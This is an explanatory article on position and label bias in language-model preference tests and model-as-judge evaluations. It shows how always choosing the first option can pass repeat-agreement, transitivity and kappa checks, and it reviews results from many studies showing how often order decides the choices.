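# Position bias in language model preference tests, and how it can pass for consistency

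## What does a forced choice measure?

Position bias is the tendency of a language model to choose an option because of its place in a list, regardless of what the option says. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation. To find out what a model prefers, researchers commonly show it hundreds or thousands of pairs of options and have it name one from each pair. The question is a forced choice if the model must name one of the options and cannot decline or call a tie. A model that always names the first option will give very regular answers, but researchers will learn nothing from them about which options it prefers.

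Some researchers use forced choices to audit the values of models. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 described states of the world. Developers use them in welfare assessments, which ask whether a model has interests that deserve respect. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a ranking of 3,640 tasks fitted to the model's pairwise choices. Social scientists put survey questions to models as stand-ins for human respondents. Models also often judge other models' answers, and a position bias can make them pick the wrong one. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), which tests models that compare two audio recordings and allows ties, a model named SpeechJudge was on average 29.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer was the second recording than when it was the first.

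### Content, slot and label

Here is a complete prompt of the usual kind:

> Which of these two tasks would you rather do?
>
> A. Write a short poem about a lighthouse.
>
> B. Put forty surnames into alphabetical order.
>
> Answer with one letter only, A or B.

Suppose the model replies "A", which here is the label of the first option, the poem. It may have chosen the poem for its content. It may have chosen whichever option came first, in which case it would have picked the surnames had they been listed first. Or it may prefer the letter A. Position bias is a tendency to choose a particular slot, or place in the list, regardless of which option fills it, and label bias is the same tendency for a label.

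Swapping the two tasks and asking again separates the effect of content from the effects of slot and label. But if the letters stay in place, the swap doesn't separate slot from label, because whichever task comes first is also task A. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, separated the two in multiple-choice exams. They shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C, and in a second test they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, took a similar precaution in a preference test. They labeled each pair with two random letters and showed it in both orders. If an experimenter doesn't separate slot from label, a result reported as position bias may be label bias.

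### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. From the prompt it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who had models choose between investment portfolios by a single token, write the rule as

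$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the draw. Say that only "A" and "B" have any real probability, and that the logit of "A" is higher by 2. At temperature 1 the model then answers "A" 88% of the time, and at temperature 0.5 it does so 98% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest logit always wins, however small its lead. A lead of 0.01, which at temperature 1 is practically a coin toss, becomes a perfect record of "A".

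If we run the lighthouse prompt a hundred times, the draws are independent given the prompt. They are good evidence about the probability of "A" after this exact text, but poor evidence about the model's preference between poems and surnames, because the poem comes first in every run. A lead of 2 logits may come entirely from the poem, entirely from the first slot or the letter A, or from some mixture that stays the same across runs. A thousand more runs would give a more precise estimate of the total lead but still wouldn't separate these effects. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, lists the related mistake of analysing 1,000 outputs of one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

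Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends on the reasoning as well as the prompt, and because the reasoning is randomly sampled, it can differ between two runs of the same prompt. Chawla and colleagues let such models reason and recorded only the final choice. Buchanan and Foster required a one-token answer, which they liken to fast, associative judgement in people, so their results may not hold for the same models when they can reason first. Reasoning may well change how much the order of the options matters, but repeating a prompt can't show by how much, because every run uses the same order, with or without reasoning.

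### Preference without feelings

In everyday speech, a preference involves liking or wanting something. Most of the experimental literature uses a weaker definition. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), who tested 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*, use the word for stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. They point out that this lets them leave aside whether AIs are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla and colleagues mean only that a model behaves as if its choices came from a ranking, and they make no claim about the internal mechanism.

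Here, a preference is a stable disposition to choose based on the content of the options. The definition has to mention content because a habit of picking the first option is also a stable disposition to choose. A model prefers the poem to the surnames if it tends to pick the poem whatever its position or letter label. Using the word "preference" doesn't imply that the model has feelings or that it lacks them.

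Wang and colleagues also insist on a different distinction, between stated and revealed preferences. Their models had to carry out the task they picked, or at least start on it, so that a choice had a consequence. This answers the worry that a model will name one task and, when it comes to the work, favour another. It doesn't by itself answer the worry about order. A model that names whatever comes first and then dutifully does it has acted on its choice without responding to the content at all. (The experimenters knew this: they randomised which task came first and corrected their scores for position.)

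A forced choice also leaves no way to express indifference, which choice theory allows alongside a preference for either option. In one of the data sets that Chawla and colleagues used, people had compared pairs of jokes and could mark "neither funnier", but the models had no such option. Some models refuse to choose anyway, or say that they are picking at random, especially in hard ethical cases. The experimenters discarded any reply that didn't match one of the two labels, so every remaining reply picks an option, even on pairs where the model would have called a tie.

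### Two respondents, four kinds of consistency

It helps to have two imaginary respondents at hand. The reader reads both options and prefers X, whatever its slot or label. The first-slot picker reads nothing and always picks the first slot. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, describe the second character as a student who marks the first option on every exam question without looking at it. Let X be the poem:

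| Order of the options | The reader answers | The first-slot picker answers |
|---|---|---|
| A. poem, B. surnames | A (the poem) | A (the poem) |
| A. surnames, B. poem | B (the poem) | A (the surnames) |

An experimenter who uses only the first order will get identical data from both.

When researchers call a model consistent, they may mean any of four properties. Repeat agreement is how often the model gives the same answer when the identical prompt runs again. The reader and the first-slot picker both score 100% on it. Order agreement is how often the model chooses the same option after the options have changed places. On this measure, the reader scores 100% and the first-slot picker scores zero. *ParaPairAudioBench* calls order agreement simply "consistency", so it helps to check which property each paper measures.

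Real models fall somewhere between the two respondents, and the two figures can differ a good deal for the same model. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which replicates seven political science studies, reports that one model picked the same winner in 98.6% of cases when given 493 pairwise requests a second time. Swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one study and 8.5% in another. Chance alone would produce roughly the 1.4% disagreement seen on identical requests, so order seems to have caused most of the changes after a swap. These changes had little effect on the scores in this instance, as scores from the forward and reversed presentations correlated at 0.982. The swaps show that this model was much closer to the reader than to the first-slot picker, which the 98.6% agreement on repeated requests could not have shown.

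Stability under rewording is how often a model makes the same choice when the question is rephrased without changing its meaning. Chawla and colleagues worded each question four ways. For the jokes, two of the four wordings cast the model as a comedian. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas by Oh and Demberg (2025) in which merely replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the preferences that earlier work had found in GPT models.

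Transitivity, unlike the other three, concerns several pairs. It requires that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. A violation is called a cycle. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, produced one when Chawla and colleagues asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Three pairs can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a respondent who tossed a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples. Researchers therefore take a much lower rate as a sign that the choices reflect some ranking.

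Psychologists distinguish a measurement's reliability, which is its consistency, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale jammed at 70 kilograms is perfectly reliable because it gives the same reading every morning, but it is worthless as a measure of weight. Stepping on it again won't expose the fault, but putting a suitcase on it will. Likewise, exchanging the options in a preference test can expose a position bias that running the same prompt again would miss.

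*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) states the textbook rule that high reliability is necessary but not sufficient for high validity. High reliability is easy to get from language models. Lin notes that temperature 0 yields near-perfect agreement between test and retest, and that scores can be "reproducible yet invalid" when a bias pushes them the same way each time.

### From choices to scores

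A few thousand pairwise choices are hard to read, so researchers usually boil them down to one score per option. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives every option $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(s_i - s_j))}$$

Only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of 1 means the higher option wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 means it wins about 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If the poem beats the surnames in 73 of 100 trials, the best fit puts the poem about 1 point ahead. If the surnames beat filling in a tax form by the same margin, the poem should lead the tax form by 2 points and win about 88% of the time. Chess Elo ratings are the same scores on a stretched scale, where a lead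 of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

The formula assumes a single ranking with some noise around it, and that assumption can fail. Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on four sets of questions. In nearly every combination of model and question set, the cycles were larger than any single set of scores plus independent noise could explain, including when they held wording and order fixed. They propose that a model's choices mix several rankings, each consistent on its own.

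For the question of order, the more harmful assumption is that a model favors a label because of the option it stands for. When there are only two possible answers, the softmax rule has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with $u_i/\tau$ in place of $s_i$, so Buchanan and Foster can treat logits as a measure of how much a model values an option. But the logits belong to the tokens "A" and "B" in one particular prompt, while the scores are supposed to belong to the poem and the surnames. Treating the logits as scores therefore assumes that "A" led because of the poem. The basic formula has no term for slot or label, so any effect of these is included in the scores of the options that happened to have them.

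## How can always choosing the first option look like a consistent preference?

Researchers usually check that a model's choices are stable before interpreting them. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, Jee and Shaw (2026) had eight models choose between films, 20,000 times per model, and ran five checks. They asked the same question ten times, reworded it, compared the rankings from five separate runs, counted cycles, and tested whether the fitted scores predicted pairs left out of the fit. The models met every threshold that Jee and Shaw had set in advance.

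A respondent that always picks the first option can pass all five checks or fail all five without reading the options, depending on how the experimenter orders each pair.

### Repeating and rewording the question

A model that always chooses the first option will give the same answer whenever it sees an identical prompt. Its answers also stay the same when the question is changed from "Which would you rather do?" to "Which task appeals to you more?", because the rewording doesn't change the order of the options.

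A model that chooses by position will give the same answers when the options are relabelled. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option. At some time horizons, most of the models gave nearly the same answers when the labels changed from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". In a separate test that swapped the order of the options, one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, did so badly at horizons of one to five years that the paper describes its behaviour as essentially "pick whatever appears first".

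Few real models are as strict as the imaginary picker. Suppose a model ignores the options but names the first slot only with probability $p$. Two runs of the same prompt agree if both name the first slot or both name the second, so

$$\text{repeat agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If a model chooses between two options by position alone, a stronger position bias makes it more likely to give the same answer when asked twice with the options in the same order. The two answers match 50% of the time if the model has no position bias, 58% if it picks the first option 70% of the time, and 82% if it picks the first option 90% of the time.

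Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, saw something very similar in models that judge computer code. They showed Qwen2.5-Coder-3B two programs, one of them correct, and it agreed with its own earlier verdict on only 58.6% of the code-generation items. Then they added a note that the first assistant communicates in a confident, constructive tone. Repeat agreement jumped to 86.1%. But the model was now right 92.6% of the time when the correct program came first and 8.4% of the time when it came second, which means that it picked the first program about 92% of the time whether or not it was the correct one. Put 0.92 into the formula and it gives 85%, so a model that ignored the code entirely would have been about as repeatable. (The push came from the note attached to the first slot, not from order alone, but the arithmetic is the same.)

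Shuffling the options again before each repeat exposes a model that always picks the first one. The model then chooses the same task twice only if that task happens to come first both times, so repeat agreement drops to 50%. This works only if the experimenter records which task won, because the chosen letter will still be "A" every time and look perfectly stable.

Jee and Shaw's repeat check measured the share of ten answers that matched the most common answer, and their models scored between 95.9% and 100%. The meaning of these scores depends on whether the order of the films changed between calls. If the order was randomized for each call, a model that always picks the first option would average about 62%, because ten random orders usually don't split evenly. The models' scores would then be good evidence that they responded to the films. If all ten calls used the same order, a model that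 always picks the first option would score 100%, so a high score would not distinguish position bias from a consistent preference between the films.

### Cycles and rankings

A model that always picks the first option can also pass a test of transitivity, which looks tougher because it connects the answers to different prompts. Suppose an experimenter numbers the poem 1, the surnames 2 and the tax form 3. The simplest program for generating pairs runs down the list and produces 1 against 2, 1 against 3, and 2 against 3, always with the lower number first. The model then chooses the poem over both other tasks and the surnames over the tax form. These choices form a perfect ranking, but it is just the order of the experimenter's list.

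A longer list gives the same result. Option $i$ beats option $j$ exactly when $i$ is smaller than $j$, and "smaller than" is a transitive relation, so the choices contain no cycles. The Bradley-Terry fit also looks very good. Option 1 wins every comparison, and the best-fitting scores move apart without limit unless the software adds a small correction, as Jee and Shaw's did. Scores fitted to most of the pairs will correctly predict nearly all the others. The exceptions are pairs of neighbours on the list, which have the same record against every other option. If the experimenter had sorted the tasks alphabetically, the same model would have appeared to hold quite different values.

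Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) used this design in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*. They took 1,140 exam questions with four possible answers each and had five models compare every pair of answers in both orders. They entered the results in a grid, with comparisons that showed the lower-numbered answer first in one half and the reversed comparisons in the other. The two halves disagreed, so the researchers scored transitivity in each half separately. The models scored 89% to 97%, compared with 59% expected from random choices. But the same answer won in both orders for only 67% to 83% of pairs.

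A model that always picks the first option would score 100% on the first of these measures and zero on the second. Scoring each half of the grid separately leaves out the comparison between the halves, which is the only one that would reveal the position bias. Some of the transitivity in that experiment may well have come from list positions rather than from the answers, and we can't tell how much from the transitivity scores alone.

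Many experimenters randomise the order of each pair instead. The picker's choice in each pair is then as random as the order, so on average a quarter of all triples are cycles, just as for a respondent who tosses coins. With 20 tasks, about 285 of the 1,140 triples would be cycles, so anyone who counts them will notice that something is wrong.

An experimenter who looks only at the scores, without counting how often the model chose the first option, may not notice the bias. Each of the 20 tasks appears in 19 pairs and is listed first in about half of them, but the task listed first most often will typically be first in 13 or 14. It wins all of those pairs, so it tops the ranking. If the experimenter reuses the same file of prompts for a second run, the entire ranking repeats exactly. A new random order would produce an unrelated ranking.

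Finally, the experimenter may show each pair in both orders and average the results. A model that always chooses the first option then picks each task once in every pair, so each task's pooled share, the fraction of choices it wins across both orders, is 0.5. The usual test for shares is weak stochastic transitivity: if X beats Y at least half the time and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least half the time. Shares that are all 0.5 pass trivially. Averaging does prevent a false ranking, since all the fitted scores come out equal, but reporting "no violations of transitivity" would still be misleading, because the model's choices never depended on the tasks.

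The picker's results under each design are:

| Order of the options in each pair | Repeat agreement | Cycles | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower list number first | 100% | None | The experimenter's list |
| One random order, reused in every run | 100% | 25% of triples on average | Accidental, but identical in every run |
| New random order in every run | 50% | 25% of triples on average | Accidental, and different in every run |
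| Both orders, averaged | 100% within each order | None | All options tied |

Jee and Shaw randomised the order of the options, so their cycle count can help distinguish consistent preferences from always picking the first option. A model that always picked first would produce cycles in 25% of triples, while their models produced them in 3.8% to 12.7%. Their fitted scores predicted 69% to 83% of the comparisons in held-out pairs, against 50% for a model that always picked first. None of their eight models simply chose by position, although order may still have decided many close pairs.

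*JEV versus LLMs* reports an even lower rate of cycles for JEV, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and doesn't write text. When JEV compared every pair among 80 survey answers, only 639 of 82,160 triples (0.8%) were cycles. This rate alone is weak evidence of a consistent preference, because a picker that always chooses the first option can produce no cycles. The close match between JEV's scores from the two presentation orders is much stronger evidence. In a full set of comparisons, the picker's scores from the two orders would have a correlation of −1, since each of its wins in one order becomes a loss in the other.

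### Agreement between models, and Cohen's kappa

Models can make the same choices because they share a position bias, even if they don't have similar values. Two models that always pick the first option agree on 100% of the prompts if both see the options in the same order. Two models that ignore the content of the options and independently pick the first one 90% of the time agree on about 82%.

Statisticians have a standard correction for agreement that arises by chance. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with $p_e$, the agreement one would expect if each respondent kept its overall mix of answers but gave them independently of the other:

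$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Whether it reveals that two models always pick the first option depends on how the experimenter codes their answers.

Suppose we code the answers to 100 pairs by letter. Both pickers answer "A" every time, so $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 1. Kappa is then 0/0, which is undefined, so the experimenter at least gets a warning. If each picker occasionally slips, independently of the other, kappa is close to 0, which correctly indicates almost no agreement beyond chance.

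In a preference study, though, it is more natural to code the answer by the option that won. Suppose the experimenter randomised the orders once, and the task with the lower list number came first in 50 of the 100 pairs. Both pickers choose the lower-numbered task in those 50 pairs and the higher-numbered one in the other 50. Their answers are now evenly balanced, so chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

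The observed agreement is still 1, and kappa is $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 1$. The correction allows for respondents who agree because both favour one answer category, but not for those who agree because both follow the same irrelevant feature of the prompt, which counts as real agreement under kappa. The calculation is the same for one picker that takes the test twice.

Drawing a separate random order of options for each model or run prevents this false consistency. Agreement between two pickers that always choose the first option then falls to 50%, and kappa falls to 0.

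Repeating the test with new random orders also gives a rough measure of a milder bias. A pair is order-decided if the model picks the same slot in both orders (some papers call this a flip or a position lock). If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a share $q$ of its pairs are order-decided, its repeat agreement with one fixed order is 100%, whatever $q$ is. With new random orders, it picks a different option on half of the order-decided pairs and on no others, so its agreement is $1 - q/2$. Agreement of 90%, which most people would find reassuring, means that order decided one pair in five.

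Kappa can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found this problem in RewardBench, a set of 2,981 pairs of answers, while working on *Reliability without Validity*, a large study of models that judge other models' answers. The standard program for loading the pairs always puts the better answer first, so the correct verdict is always "A". The agreement expected by chance is then the judge's share of "A" verdicts, which is also its accuracy, so kappa is 0 for both excellent and terrible judges. After the researchers randomised the order within each pair, the judges' kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898.

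One study used a fixed random seed, so every judge saw the same pairs in the same shuffled order. This did no harm because the study compared each judge with the correct answers, and a judge that always picked the first option would be right half the time and get a kappa of 0. If the study had compared the judges with each other, two judges that always picked the first option would have got a kappa of 1. Preference studies have no correct answers, so they have to rely on agreement between runs or between models, where position bias is most misleading.

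### When one option is correct

Tests with correct answers show how far a fixed order can distort a result. If a model always chooses the first option, its accuracy depends only on how often the experimenter puts the correct option first. It scores 100% if the correct option always comes first and 50% if it comes first half the time.

*QFrBLiMa* (2026), a benchmark on regional features of Quebec French, includes as a reference an imaginary judge that always answers "A". This judge is right about half the time in each order, and right in exactly one order for every pair. Three real models, Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 and Aya Expanse, were right in exactly one order on 79% to 84% of pairs. If each pair had been tested only once, in random order, they would have been right about half the time and looked as if they were guessing. But a guesser is right in both orders on 25% of pairs, and these models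 were right in both on only 7% to 12%. They habitually favored one position, which overall accuracy doesn't reveal.

A fixed order produced a far more flattering result in Jan Kirin's April 2026 paper, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, which Kirin corrected in November 2026. Kirin trained a small network, the evaluator, to read a language model's internal activity as the model processed two replies, and to pick the reply a person had preferred. The original paper reported 95.2% accuracy, and a rerun for the corrected version gave 94.9%.

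In both tests the preferred reply always came first. When Kirin swapped the replies, accuracy fell to 19.2%. The evaluator chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of the 8,552 pairs, so it was right in both orders on only about 19% of them and wrong in both on about 5%. Averaging its scores over the two orders gave an accuracy of 64.7%, so its scores were somewhat related to human preferences, but far less than 95% accuracy suggests.

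The original paper included a swap check, and the evaluator passed it. Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found that the scores moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.94, as they should if the evaluator responds to content. But adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Suppose a positive score means that the evaluator picks the first reply, and that the content of three pairs is worth +1, +0.5 and −0.5 when the preferred reply comes first. If the evaluator also adds 2 points for whichever reply comes first, the scores are 3, 2.5 and 1.5 in one order and 1, 1.5 and 2.5 in the other. The correlation is −1, even though the evaluator picked the first reply all six times.

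The bias also gave a misleading picture of how training affected accuracy. Measured with the preferred reply first, accuracy rose from 83.3% after one pass through the training data to 95.2% after two, then fell to 62.4% after five. Kirin originally attributed the peak to a training schedule that happened to stop at the right moment. But averaged over both orders, accuracy rose slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%, with no collapse. The large rise and fall came from changes in how strongly the evaluator favoured the first slot. Kirin's evaluator is a purpose-built network, not a chat model answering a question, so its results don't establish how common the problem is in preference tests. They do show that an evaluator with about 65% accuracy can appear to have 95%, and that a swap check using the wrong statistic may miss the bias.

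Another common precaution is to include some easy questions as an attention check, but a model can answer those correctly and still choose by position when the question is hard. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), models compared two responses using a list of criteria. On control pairs with a clear answer, they were 100% accurate in both orders. On 1,345 pairs for which the criteria conflicted, five of the models chose the same response in both orders only 4.6% to 13.1% of the time. Order did not decide all the other pairs, because the models sometimes named no winner. These models always took the most probable token, as at temperature 0, so rerunning the same prompts would have produced almost the same answers and made the choices look settled.

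### Repeatable judges that depend on order

A model can make the same choice each time it sees a pair of answers in the same order, yet change its choice when the order is reversed. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured both repetitional consistency, which is agreement across repeats, and positional consistency, which is agreement across orders, in nine models that judged pairs of answers. On a benchmark of software design tasks, Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time, scored 0.90 for repetitional consistency but chose the same answer in both orders for only 22.7% of pairs, mostly because it favoured whichever came second.

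Their repetition score of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds. It is the share of three runs that gave the most common answer, and random choices between two answers would average 0.75. They also measured it on small samples of 24 prompts per task. The order result is much harder to explain by chance, because only 22.7% of choices stayed the same in both orders, while random choices would match half the time.

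Norman and colleagues looked for the same combination on a larger scale in March and April 2026. They ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, at temperature 0, and collected about 541,000 judgments. They measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favor the first slot, so a judge that always picks the first slot would get the maximum of 0.5. They predicted that at least one judge would have a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10, a combination they call the consistency-bias paradox.

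Two judges gave very consistent answers across repeated runs but also showed position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had both the highest test-retest reliability in the study (0.992) and the highest position bias (0.192). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. The reliability figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle several runs. Alpha already corrects for chance, but as with the two pickers, the correction didn't reveal the position bias.

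The bias figures are a little puzzling. If a judge has only two possible verdicts, its position bias can't be more than half the share of pairs whose winner changes after a swap, because a pair with the same winner in both orders gives each slot one win. On MT-Bench, the verdict changed for 18.9% of Qwen 3 8B's pairs, which would limit its bias to about 0.095. But MT-Bench also allows ties, and a judge that calls many ties will have a first-slot share below one half without favouring the second slot, which may explain the difference.

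The rate of changed verdicts is therefore safer evidence, and it supports the same conclusion. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict more often than any other judge tested for this, despite being the most repeatable. On JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers, it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so on 12.2% of pairs on MT-Bench and 21.9% on JudgeBench.

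The paradox appeared in only two of the 16 judges that went through both tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost as repeatable as the two biased judges, at 0.977, but changed its verdict on only 3.5% of MT-Bench pairs. MiniMax M2.7 was the least repeatable, at 0.888, and changed its verdict on 18.1%, nearly as many as Qwen 3 8B. So we can infer very little about a judge's position bias from high repeat agreement.

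Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, including for both judges that showed the paradox. They make no claim about how the judges would behave with reasoning on.

One study's findings led to a short protocol for using a model as a judge. The user should report kappa or alpha alongside plain agreement with human labels, show every pair in both orders and report the position bias, and repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0 with stored responses disabled. The test should cover at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. If a judge's test-retest reliability is above 0.95, its position bias must also be below 0.10 before the user may call it reliable.

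A model that always picks the first option would get a perfect score on the repetition step and the worst possible score on the position step. The position step matters most for preference research, because preference questions have no correct answers and so there is no accuracy to correct for chance. However, the position bias measure misses order effects that cancel out. A model that always picks the first option on 30% of pairs and the second on another 30% has a position bias of zero, even though order decided 60% of its choices. Also reporting the share of pairs decided by order would reveal these effects.

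Repeating a prompt is still useful, because without the repeat figure nobody can tell whether a change after a swap is due to the swap. Shi and colleagues used their repetition scores to argue that position bias wasn't just random variation. The repeated requests to JEV served the same purpose.

*JEV versus LLMs* tested swaps in two studies. JEV leaned slightly towards the second slot in one and had almost no overall lean in the other, although swapping the options changed the winner about equally often in both. In the study with the lean, swapping changed the winner for 36.6% of the 5,537 pairs on which JEV was least confident, but for none of the 12,103 pairs on which it gave its choice a probability above 0.95.

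## How often do current models choose by position, and why?

In tests of current models, the order of the options decides anywhere from almost none of the choices to all of them. The results differ as much between tasks as between models, so a figure for position bias means little without a description of the task.

Some of the lowest figures come from models that compare two answers to a question. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed model judges 439 pairs of responses in both orders. They also sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat, to remove changes due to chance. After this correction, swapping the responses changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 21 and 37 in 100 for two judges from 2024.

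These judges had help. The prompt told them to ignore the order and to explain their verdict before giving it, and the data set marked one response in each pair as the better one. A preference test often asks for a bare letter and offers two options with no right answer. Won and colleagues did this with 18 value dilemmas, such as consistency against mercy. They put each dilemma to nine models 40 times, half of them in each order, and counted the dilemmas on which a model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. GPT-5.5 had none, Claude Opus 4.8 had 11 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had all 18. The other six models had between one and nine. An indifferent model would get about six by chance, so only the counts for Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek are clearly too high. (Both fell sharply when the models could reason first.)

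Models also differ in how often they choose by position on questions of pure taste. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models which of two baby names they preferred. They presented each model with 200 pairs in both orders, using 50 wordings of the question, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini chose the name listed first 51% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 82% of the time. If Haiku always answered a given prompt the same way, 82% would mean that order decided at least 64% of its choices.

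How often a model chooses by position can depend more on the task than on the model. *Maya a1* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items when the options rotated in three classification tasks with clear answers. Buchanan and Foster had the same model choose between two investment portfolios of about equal value, showing each pair in both orders. It picked the same slot both times for 35.6% of the pairs.

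The figures below count different things, so they can't be averaged or ranked against each other:

| Task | Source | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification with clear answers | *Maya a1* | Items on which the answer changes when options rotate | 0% to 2.4% (one model, three tasks) |
| Judging two responses | Lukassen and colleagues | Verdicts that change after a swap, beyond chance | 6% or less (five judges of 2026) |
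| Portfolios of about equal value | Buchanan and Foster | Pairs on which the same slot wins in both orders | 27% to 59% (seven open models) |
| Value dilemmas | Won and colleagues | Dilemmas with the same usual letter in both orders | 0% to 100% (nine models) |
| Baby names | Blumer and colleagues | Choices of the first name, where 50% means no lean | 51% to 82% (five models) |

On the scale from 0 to 0.5 that Norman and colleagues used, their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192.

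The slot a model favours can change with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 leans heavily towards the first of two names. But when it judged summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked the same slot in both orders for 795 pairs, and it picked the second slot in 794 of them. On the value dilemmas, it gave the same usual letter in both orders in only 1 of 18 cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never followed the content in the dilemmas, but it showed almost no position bias on the summaries. So we can't measure a model's bias on one task and use the result to correct for its bias on another.

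### Why close choices are the vulnerable ones

Suppose that being listed first adds a fixed amount $b$ to an option's logit, and that the poem's content gives it a lead of $d$ over the surnames. The poem's total lead is then $d + b$ when it comes first and $d - b$ when it comes second. At temperature 0, the model chooses the poem in both orders if $d$ is greater than $b$. If $d$ is between $-b$ and $b$, the model chooses whichever option comes first.

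With a push of 1 logit and a temperature of 1, the model chooses the poem this often:

| Content lead of the poem | Poem first | Poem second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.3% |

The position bias is equally strong in every row, but it changes the model's usual choice only in the first two, so easy control pairs can fail to reveal it.

Buchanan and Foster found this pattern in seven open models. They built three kinds of portfolio pairs and showed each pair in both orders. In the first kind, one portfolio was plainly better, and order decided none of 1,260 pairs. In the second, one portfolio offered a higher return at a higher risk, and order decided 14%. In the third, the two portfolios had equal value according to a formula for the model's own attitude to risk, and order decided 42%. The average content lead, in logits corrected for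 position, fell from 6.1 to 4.2 to 1.8 across the three kinds.

Another test used pairs in which both letters stood for the same portfolio, so the content could not favour either. On an index that reaches 1 when a model splits its probability evenly between the letters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 and Gemma 4 31B scored zero. Gemma had a strong leaning towards one letter, but clear content hid it on the classification items, where the model hardly ever changed its answer.

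*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) varied the difficulty of the choice more directly. The study gave five models 7,609 questions from an Italian reading test, each with one correct answer and one plausible but wrong answer. It first supplied the passage that contains the answer, then withheld it. Finally, it replaced both answers with absurd ones unrelated to the question and arbitrarily treated one as the target.

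The table gives the target answer's share of choices when it came first, minus its share when it came second, in percentage points. A positive number means a lean towards the first slot:

| Model | With the passage | Without the passage | Two absurd answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 | +3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | +2.1 | +15.3 | +35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | +1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
| Phi-4 14B | +1.1 | −12.4 | +41.7 |
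| Llama 3.1 8B | +9.4 | +37.4 | +54.0 |

When the models were given the passage, order had almost no effect on four of the five. Every model's gap grew with each step up in difficulty, although Phi-4's changed direction along the way. Labruna and colleagues call the growth exponential. Three levels of difficulty are too few to establish that, but the growth is steep. Some of the growth comes from missing answers. Without the passage, for example, Llama gave no valid answer to 507 questions in one order and 2,026 in the other, and the tally appears to count such replies as wrong. The models are also old by now, and only the pattern, which matches the results for portfolios, carries over to newer ones.

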